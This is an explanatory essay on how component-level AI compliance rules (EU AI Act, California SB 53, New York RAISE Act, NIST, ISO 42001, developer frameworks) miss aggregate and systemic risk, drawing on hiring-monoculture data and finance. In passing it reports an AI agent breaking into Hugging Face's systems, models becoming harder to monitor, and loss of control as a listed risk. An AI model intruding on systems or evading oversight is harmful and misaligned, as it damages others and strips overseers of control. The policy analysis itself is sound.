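# Compliance with component-level rules and protection against aggregate risk from AI

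## What is the difference between a compliant part and a safe whole?

Most rules for artificial intelligence apply to a single model, product, release or company. A regulator, an auditor or the developer's own review team decides whether it meets a set of requirements. But some harms come from the combined effect of many systems in use at once, and they can occur even when every system has passed its review. Engineers already knew this problem from spacecraft and chemical plants, and bank supervisors knew it from financial crises.

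### The same applicants, rejected everywhere

Suppose ten employers each use a model to screen job applications, and each model rejects 40% of applicants. Each model has passed its employer's tests for accuracy and bias. If the models decide independently of one another, a person who applies to all ten employers has about a one in 10,000 chance of being rejected by all of them (0.4 to the tenth power). If the models all rank people the same way, the chance is 40%. The ten test reports could be identical in both cases, because no test of a single model measures the correlation between its decisions and those of the other models.

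Real data fall between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model scores their play and recommends those above a threshold. Some employers shared a model, but more often they had different models that the vendor had built from the same games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers ran the same calculation on an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that probably had few screening vendors in common. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent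 decisions would produce.

The pymetrics records also show that an audit pooled across positions can miss discrimination in individual ones. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators may investigate a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Pooled across all positions, the vendor's models pass: they recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, which is how they read the federal guidance, and found that 10.6% of positions fell short for Black applicants. Testing each position would catch this problem, but it would not help the 4%, who could exist even if every position passed.

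One can dispute whether those 4% suffered a harm that anyone should try to prevent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm. If firms hire in turn from one common ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. If they use different algorithms, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up jobless when each firm hires one person and has a different first choice. Sharing an algorithm therefore changes who ends up jobless, and it may even make discrimination easier to spot.

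This is a good argument against the claim that shared algorithms raise unemployment. It is weaker against the worry that the same people are rejected repeatedly, since a long spell without work lowers their chance of later interviews. The data don't show how serious this problem is, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and some of the 4% may have suited none of the jobs. The dispute shows that we have to decide which losses count before we can judge whether a whole is safe.

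### Compliance and safety

A *component* is the single unit that a rule or review covers: a model, an AI system, a release decision or a firm. A *component-level rule* is a requirement that an inspector can check by examining one component alone. *Compliance* means that a component meets the written requirements that apply to it. In a *policy review*, a developer or deployer checks a planned release against its own rules. *Aggregate risk* is the risk of harm that appears only in the combined effect of many components, uses or interactions.

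Scholars of regulation make a similar but slightly different distinction. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, which covers safety rules for hazardous industries in the United States, separates micro-level rules, which target individual components of a larger problem or pathways to it, from macro-level rules, which target the larger problem itself. Either kind can prescribe means or ends, which gives four basic designs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), interest has grown in macro-level rules about means, which require a firm to run a management system that identifies, ranks and reduces its safety risks. Such a rule is broader than an instruction to fit a certain valve, but it is still a component-level rule in the sense used here, because an inspector can check it by visiting one firm. Every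 bank in a country could meet such a rule with an excellent system for managing its own risks, while all of them relied on the same AI model.

A component is compliant if it meets a written rule, but safety depends on what happens in the setting where the system is used. In *Safety-III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, as identified by the people with a stake in the system. She uses the example of a gun to show why the setting matters. Pointing a gun away from oneself and firing it is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall, although the gun works equally well in both places.

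A gun that works well is reliable, but people often mistake reliability for safety. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. They argue that an engineer can judge a valve's reliability by examining it, but cannot learn from the valve alone whether the plant is acceptably safe. Compliance, like reliability, compares a component with a specification, and neither can reveal that the specification left something out.

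NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its designers had not accounted for an interaction between the landing legs and the onboard software. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. Dulac and colleagues stress that the legs and the software both performed correctly.

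Organisations can fail in the same way. Dulac and colleagues cite an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident in which different people made decisions about vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, schedules and operation without knowing how their decisions affected one another. Each decision could be correct within its own context. A policy review that covers one release at a time likewise misses how releases affect one another.

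Whether operators follow or break the rules does not prove whether a system is safe. Dulac and colleagues note that operators have prevented accidents by ignoring prescribed procedures, and that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made the 1979 accident worse by following theirs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They write that trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because safety can be a property of the whole even when the easiest way to improve it is to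 change a part. A rule about models may therefore be well worth having, even though a model's compliance with it does not show that the whole is safe.

### Systemic risk in finance and in AI

Banking economists have long studied the failure of whole systems as a separate subject. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the probability of breakdowns in an entire system, rather than in its individual parts. It is evident when most or all of the parts move together, as when many banks in a country fail at once.

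Writers have used the term "systemic risk" for three different mechanisms. The first is a big shock that hits most of the economy almost simultaneously. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B then defaults on a debt to Bank C, and so on. The third is a common shock, which doesn't require banks to owe each other money. One bank fails, and investors withdraw their money from all banks with similar exposures while they work out which are sound.

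A chain reaction of bank failures stops at the first bank with enough capital to absorb the loss. A capital requirement, which a supervisor can check one bank at a time, therefore also protects banks further down the chain. Kaufman and Scott give the example of Continental Illinois, a large US bank that failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had lent to it or held deposits there. Congressional staff calculated that 27 of them would have become insolvent if they had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none if they had lost ten cents, more than twice the actual loss. Kaufman and Scott concluded that common shocks were more frequent than chain reactions. They wrote five years before the 2008 crisis, so their conclusion calls for some caution, but capital would interrupt a chain reaction even if they were wrong about how often one occurs.

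Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, defines systemic risk as the risk that an economic shock triggers the failure of a chain of markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and so makes capital more expensive or harder to obtain. This is more specific than the article's best-known wording, which describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Later writers have credited that wording to Schwarcz, but the article quotes it from Kaufman. Schwarcz explains that firms do not prevent such chains by themselves because financial stability resembles a common pasture. Each firm keeps the gains from its own risk-taking but shares the damage with everybody else, so without regulation none has enough reason to hold back.

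One of Schwarcz's examples is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly defaulted in 1998. If it had defaulted, its trading partners would have immediately closed out their positions with it. This would have been a sensible precaution for any one of them, and the losses would have been small at existing prices. But if they had all done it together, prices would have moved sharply and the losses would have grown. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts to avoid that outcome.

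Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, carry the concept over to AI. They propose four criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic:

- the scale and scope of the expected damage;
- collective harm, meaning harm that exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer, as when an institution stops functioning;
- the possibility that the harm is irreversible;
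- complexity, such as close connections between systems, which lets a local failure spread in ways that are hard to predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How the harm arises | Example from Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model or platform | A leading language model produces biased outputs, which spread to hiring, lending and content moderation |
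| Several models | Different models fail in step | Institutions use models with similar training data, and herd behaviour amplifies market swings |
| Model with platform | A large platform spreads a model's outputs or feeds them back | Recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement create echo chambers |
| Model with institution | A public or financial body builds a model into its decisions | Predictive policing systems carry past bias into the allocation of police resources |

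The hiring case fits this scheme only in part. It lies between the first two levels, since some employers shared a model and others had separate models from one vendor. Its scale could be large, and long unemployment can do lasting damage. But one employer's rejection does not cause the next, and the labour market keeps working while some people remain shut out of it. The case counts as aggregate risk whether or not it is also systemic risk. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly still, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues object that this runs against decades of research in finance, which focuses much more on how components interact than on the properties of any one of them.

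### Four routes from compliant parts to a harmful total

The four levels sort cases by where the AI sits, but sorting them by mechanism helps show what a component-level rule can achieve. In *accumulation*, each component does a small harm that its rule permits, and these harms add up to a large one. In *correlated failure*, several components fail at once from a shared cause, such as a common model or common training data. In *combination*, parts that are harmless alone become harmful when someone joins them, as with the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander. In *interaction*, systems respond to one another and produce an outcome that none would have produced alone, as the hedge fund's trading partners might have done.

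Better component-level rules could close some of these routes but not others. Accumulation is the easiest to address, because a regulator can lower the amount of harm that each component may do. But the right limit depends on how many decisions all the systems in use make, which a regulator can't learn by examining a single component. An error rate of one in 100,000 produces ten errors in a million decisions and 10,000 in a billion.

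Stricter standards for each model help less against correlated failure. They reduce the number of errors, but the errors that remain may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate language models tend to agree more often when they are wrong, even when they come from different companies. Detecting this overlap requires comparing models with one another.

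A component-level rule can prevent a harmful combination once somebody has discovered it. The lander's software could have been required to ignore signals from the legs until the craft was close to the ground. But only someone who had studied the legs and the software together would have known to write that requirement.

Harm from interaction is the hardest kind to prevent by limiting each system separately, because what each system does depends on what the others are doing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that agents that are each safe may not be safe together, even in the favourable case where one organisation controls them all. Agents that each pursue an individually rational objective can still produce a worse result for the organisation as a whole. Bank capital requirements show that a limit on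 each part can sometimes contain even this kind of harm, if whoever sets the limit has worked out how losses spread between firms.

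## What do AI compliance regimes check?

A *compliance regime* consists of rules and the people who check whether others follow them. Five features describe a regime: the unit it examines, when it checks the unit, the standard the unit must meet, who certifies the result, and the penalty for failure. The choice of unit matters most for aggregate risk.

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI compliance regime. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring and, since December 2, 2026, apps that produce non-consensual sexual images. It places detailed duties on high-risk uses, requires notices on chatbots and deepfakes, and sets no rules for most other systems. Separate rules cover *general-purpose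 AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products.

### How the AI Act checks a high-risk system

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but their text shows how the check will work. The Commission gives software for sorting job applications as an example of a high-risk use. The Act calls the vendor that sells this software a *provider* and the employer that uses it a *deployer*.

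The provider first classifies its system. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. The provider's marketing is strong evidence of that purpose. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance-software company, warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service will not help a firm whose advertising invites high-risk use. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people, as software that ranks applicants does.

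Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 also cover firms that split a task among several small models. As Secure Privacy reads them, components that together influence a high-risk decision count as one system. This partly addresses aggregate harm from combined components, but it doesn't cover harm from ten employers that each run a separate system.

Classification does not depend on how widely a system is used. Software that screens applicants for one bakery is in the same class as software that screens them for half the employers in a country. The Commission must consider how many people a use affects when it adds to the list in Annex III, but scale plays no part when a provider applies the rule to its own system.

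The vendor must also manage risk. The European Commission's current text of *Article 9* requires it to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has chosen beforehand, and continue the process for as long as the system is in use. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the vendor is the first to judge whether it is. Other articles add requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

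Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This limit largely determines how much aggregate risk a provider has to consider. The vendor can test whether its model disadvantages women and correct it if so. But it can hardly redesign its model to avoid rejecting the same people as its competitors' models, because it can't see those models. A vendor that supplies many employers, like pymetrics in the study by Bommasani and colleagues, holds the data that would reveal repeated rejection and could vary its models. It is unclear whether Article 9 would require it to do so, because the duty concerns each system and the article does not mention repeated rejection.

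The Act does cover some effects of systems on one another. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should consider risks from a system's interaction with its environment. These passages widen what a provider should consider, but its duty to act still covers only its own system.

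The vendor then carries out a *conformity assessment*, the procedure by which a provider shows before sale that its product meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does the checking:

- For employment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider assesses itself, without any outside body.
- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant technical standards. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.
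- For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a provider doing a self-assessment verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and gives the product a CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The Commission may later require outside assessment for more uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

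Substantially modifying the system triggers a new assessment, but gaining customers does not, since the system itself stays the same. A vendor could therefore grow from ten clients to 10,000 without a new assessment, although the consequences of a shared error would grow with the number of clients.

After the sale, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs. Some deployers, chiefly public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. An ordinary private employer does not have to. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is seeking comments on a template for this assessment until January 15, 2027. These deployers will have to use the final template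 and send the results to an authority. With hundreds of assessments in the same format, an authority could look for patterns that no single deployer would notice, but the Act does not require it to.

The provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs. The European Commission's current text of *Article 72* requires this monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. This provision extends further beyond the single component than any other provision on high-risk systems. It will probably achieve little without detailed guidance, since the provider has to judge what is relevant and depends on data that deployers may not share. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance and a template, which is three months before the duties begin for most systems.

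### The product-safety model

Kaminski (2023) notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that EU lawmakers built the draft AI Act on existing product-safety law. Since 1985 they have written such law in two layers. Legislation states essential requirements, for instance that a toy must not choke a child, and European standards organisations work out the technical details. A product that follows the standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements, and its manufacturer can sell it in every member state. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn.

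Checking each product separately works well when the dangers simply add up. Toasters in different homes don't affect each other. If one in a million catches fire each year, a country with ten million can expect about ten fires a year. Limiting the risk from each toaster therefore limits the total, provided the regulator knows roughly how many there are. Product law can also deal with a defect shared by every copy of a product, because an authority can recall them all. It is much less useful when products from different makers each comply with the rules and cause harm only in combination.

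Article 82 of the Act covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous. An authority that finds such a system can require the firm responsible to remove the risk. This is sensible, because the written requirements may have missed something. But the authority still has to trace the risk to a particular system, and in the case of the applicants whom every employer rejects, each employer could blame the others.

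The model also depends on standards being ready in time, and they weren't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that late standards and slow preparation by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation postponed most high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

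### General-purpose models

A law that sorts systems by intended purpose is hard to apply to a model with no particular purpose. The first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them as generative AI spread (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, according to a Commission statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

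According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must keep certain documentation and share it with authorities or with firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Sharing documentation matters for aggregate risk because a firm that combines a model with other software needs to know the model's limits.

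Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks" (a legal term with a narrower meaning than in finance), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's examples of these risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

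A provider of a general-purpose model can show compliance by following the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. No one has to certify the model before its release. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance which risks it will accept, and reporting its assessment of each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

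### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a ceiling of €35 million or 7%.

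The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models also received questions about their extra duties.

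By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. In the best-known incident, in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That trend could affect every leading developer at once, and the Commission can study it by asking several of them the same question.

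Few people do this work. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Soares, citing a Commission official, reports that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes 38 extra people as already joining, whereas Soares writes that the Commission has only proposed these posts and that they depend on the 2027 budget.

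Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would also be a reasonable way to limit correlated failures, since a flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it. But it would leave little time for harms that many smaller systems cause together. Even with those few providers, the Office relies heavily on what they tell it. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results.

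National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but many governments missed the August 2025 deadline to name a central contact point. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight of the 27 member states had named one by March 2026.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California does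 not approve models, and it leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, so in effect it enforces commitments that each large developer wrote for itself.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a *single incident* of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Harm that accumulates across incidents does not count, so a model that contributed to one death in each of 1,000 separate incidents would fall outside the definition. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it. This is fair to the developer, but a harmful combination in which every part played a minor role could fall outside the definition too.

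Two of the law's provisions are somewhat broader. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the law also covers systems they never release. A state office also collects incident reports from all frontier developers and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring the two laws closer together, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. Financial supervisors have experience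 with risks that spread between firms, but the office's powers concern individual developers.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Kaminski points to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required companies to assess the impact of automated decisions, but it never came to a vote. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would study dangers including damage to labour markets and to economic competition, harms that usually arise from many systems together. Soares reports that since the Hugging Face incident lawmakers have also proposed requiring developers to have a "kill switch" that can shut down their models in an emergency. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends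 on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

### Voluntary standards and developers' frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as guidance that any organisation may use. NIST does not certify anyone or impose penalties. The framework describes four activities: assigning responsibility for AI risk, understanding a system's context, measuring its risks, and managing them. Kaminski classes it as enterprise risk management, in which an organisation handles risk through its internal processes.

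NIST's guidance covers more than the statutes do, perhaps because it is voluntary. The framework lists damage to the global financial system and to supply chains among the possible harms of AI. A 2024 supplement on generative AI distinguishes risks at the level of a single model or system from risks to the wider "ecosystem", and gives the example of *monocultures*, which arise when many organisations use the same model. A company that follows the guidance should at least consider this risk, but it will rarely be able to assess it because it doesn't know which models other companies use.

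ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which includes its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Unlike NIST's framework, it allows for certification by an independent auditor, who certifies the organisation's procedures rather than the safety of its products. The standard asks organisations to consider effects on society as well as on individuals, but each organisation considers only the effects of its own systems.

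AI developers' frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Under these frameworks, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards before continuing development or release. The developer's policy review uses the framework as its standard, so the same company writes the rule, conducts the test and judges the result.

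Under these frameworks, one developer's standard can also depend on its competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. Each decision can make sense for the company, but if every developer reasons this way, safeguards may weaken across the industry while each developer complies with its own framework.

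The table compares the regimes by their five features.

| Regime | Unit | Moment | Standard | Who certifies | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI system with a given purpose | Before sale and after major changes | The Act, with technical standards | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Fines, withdrawal from the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | Throughout the model's life | The Act; the Code of Practice is one way to comply | Nobody in advance; the AI Office can evaluate | Fines, restriction or removal |
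| California's SB 53 | Large developer and its frontier models | Before release, with yearly review | Mainly the developer's own framework | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer and its frontier models | Similar to California, from January 2027 | Mainly the developer's own framework | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of AI | When the organisation chooses | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | None |
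| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | First audit, then regular follow-ups | International standard | Independent auditor | Loss of the certificate |
| Developers' frameworks | Model or release | Before release or at capability thresholds | The developer's own thresholds | The developer | None, unless a law makes the framework binding |

### Why lawmakers choose component rules

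Lawmakers have good reasons to regulate one component at a time. Suppose a city limited the share of job applicants who are rejected everywhere they apply. If the share exceeded the limit, the city would have to decide whom to fine, and each employer could truthfully reply that its own model was accurate and fair and that it had no control over the others. A component-level rule avoids this problem because it names a responsible party in advance, usually the company that designed the system and can change it.

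Compliance with component rules is also easier to test. A provider can check whether a model's error rate meets a threshold, an inspector can repeat the measurement, and a court can settle a dispute between them. The total effect of thousands of systems is much harder to measure, because doing so requires data from many firms, some of it confidential, and a way to separate the effect of AI from other changes that happened at the same time.

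Component rules also give companies legal certainty. An employer can find out whether it may use recruitment software before buying it. Under a rule about the total, the same software could become unlawful because a competitor had bought it too. Few firms would invest on those terms, and small ones would suffer most because they can't influence the rest of the market. The EU also benefits, because a product that meets one set of rules can be sold in all member states. The Council of the EU's text of the Act opens with the law's purpose, which is to provide a uniform legal framework for the internal market.

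The most important argument for component rules is that they prevent a great deal of harm. A faulty medical device can injure a patient on its own, and an app that undresses people in photographs harms its victims even if no other such app exists. Bommasani and colleagues showed that testing each position separately can reveal discrimination that a pooled audit misses. It would be a mistake to neglect such cases while waiting for a way to regulate the whole labour market.

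Good rules for components can reduce aggregate harm too, as bank capital requirements do. A safeguard in a general-purpose model protects the many products that use the model, and a regulator may find it far easier to supervise 30 model providers than the thousands of firms that build on their models.

Kaminski sets out the drawbacks of this kind of regulation. It usually assumes that people will use a technology and tries to fix its faults, when it might sometimes be better not to use it. It works best for harms that are easy to quantify. It can present a political choice, such as how much risk is acceptable, as a technical one, and it typically does not compensate the injured. These objections are serious, but most would apply at least as strongly to rules about aggregate risk. A regulator trying to limit total harm would also have to quantify it and decide how much to accept, with worse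 data and no single firm to question.

Component-level rules also produce much of the evidence needed to study aggregate risk. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation and register many of those systems in an EU database, and deployers must keep logs. If an authority suspected that one flawed model was causing 50 employers to reject applicants, it would start with those records.

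## Does the legal category of "systemic risk" cover aggregate harm?

The AI Act's category of "systemic risk" covers some harm that spreads from one very capable model into many products, but leaves out most of the harm that ordinary models cause together. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to covering aggregate harm, though only within one online platform at a time.

### The definition in the AI Act

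Under Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
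- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the firms that build products on it and then to their customers.

The value-chain condition suits correlated failures that spread from a shared model. If 1,000 companies build on the same model, a flaw in it can reach all of their products. The condition fits poorly when separate models fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, but this overlap does not spread through any one model's value chain.

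The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities excludes more. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it:

- *By category.* Only the most advanced models pose this type of risk at all. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- *By degree.* The most advanced models pose a significantly greater risk than others, taking probability and severity together. Help with biological weapons qualifies if the newest models give attackers much more of it.
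- *By presence.* The risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if lesser models can do it too. Large-scale discrimination and false statements by chatbots could then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the reading by degree is correct. It matches the Act's definition of risk, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities do not include generic skills such as producing text.

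On this reading, a risk can be very large and still not be systemic. Suppose that every language model, old or new, wrongly rejects 1% of qualified job applicants, and that half of all employers use one. Many people would lose opportunities, but the law would not count the risk as systemic because the newest models would be no worse than the old ones. The total harm from all the models together does not affect the classification.

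### Which models fall under the duties

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model comes under the systemic-risk duties if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. It roughly indicates what a model can do, but not how many people will rely on it. The presumption of high-impact capabilities therefore applies to a model above the threshold with 1,000 users, but not to one below it with 100 million.

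The Commission can correct for this by designating a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The remaining criteria, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, are test results, autonomy, access to tools, the number of end-users, and the model's reach among businesses. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. According to a European Commission guidance page, autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

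The figure of 10,000 business users is the closest these rules come to measuring aggregate exposure. But designating a model only makes its provider subject to the duties. The provider must then look for "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) still defines by reference to the most advanced models. The provider of a widely used but less advanced model could therefore be subject to the duties and find that few of its model's risks qualify as systemic.

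The compute threshold is also becoming outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to only five to 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. Hacker and colleagues see the opposite problem in the definition, because an older model may no longer rank among the most advanced as newer ones appear, even though its risks and users have not changed.

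### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice turns the definition into a procedure. Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic in every case:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes an attack or accident much easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
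- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

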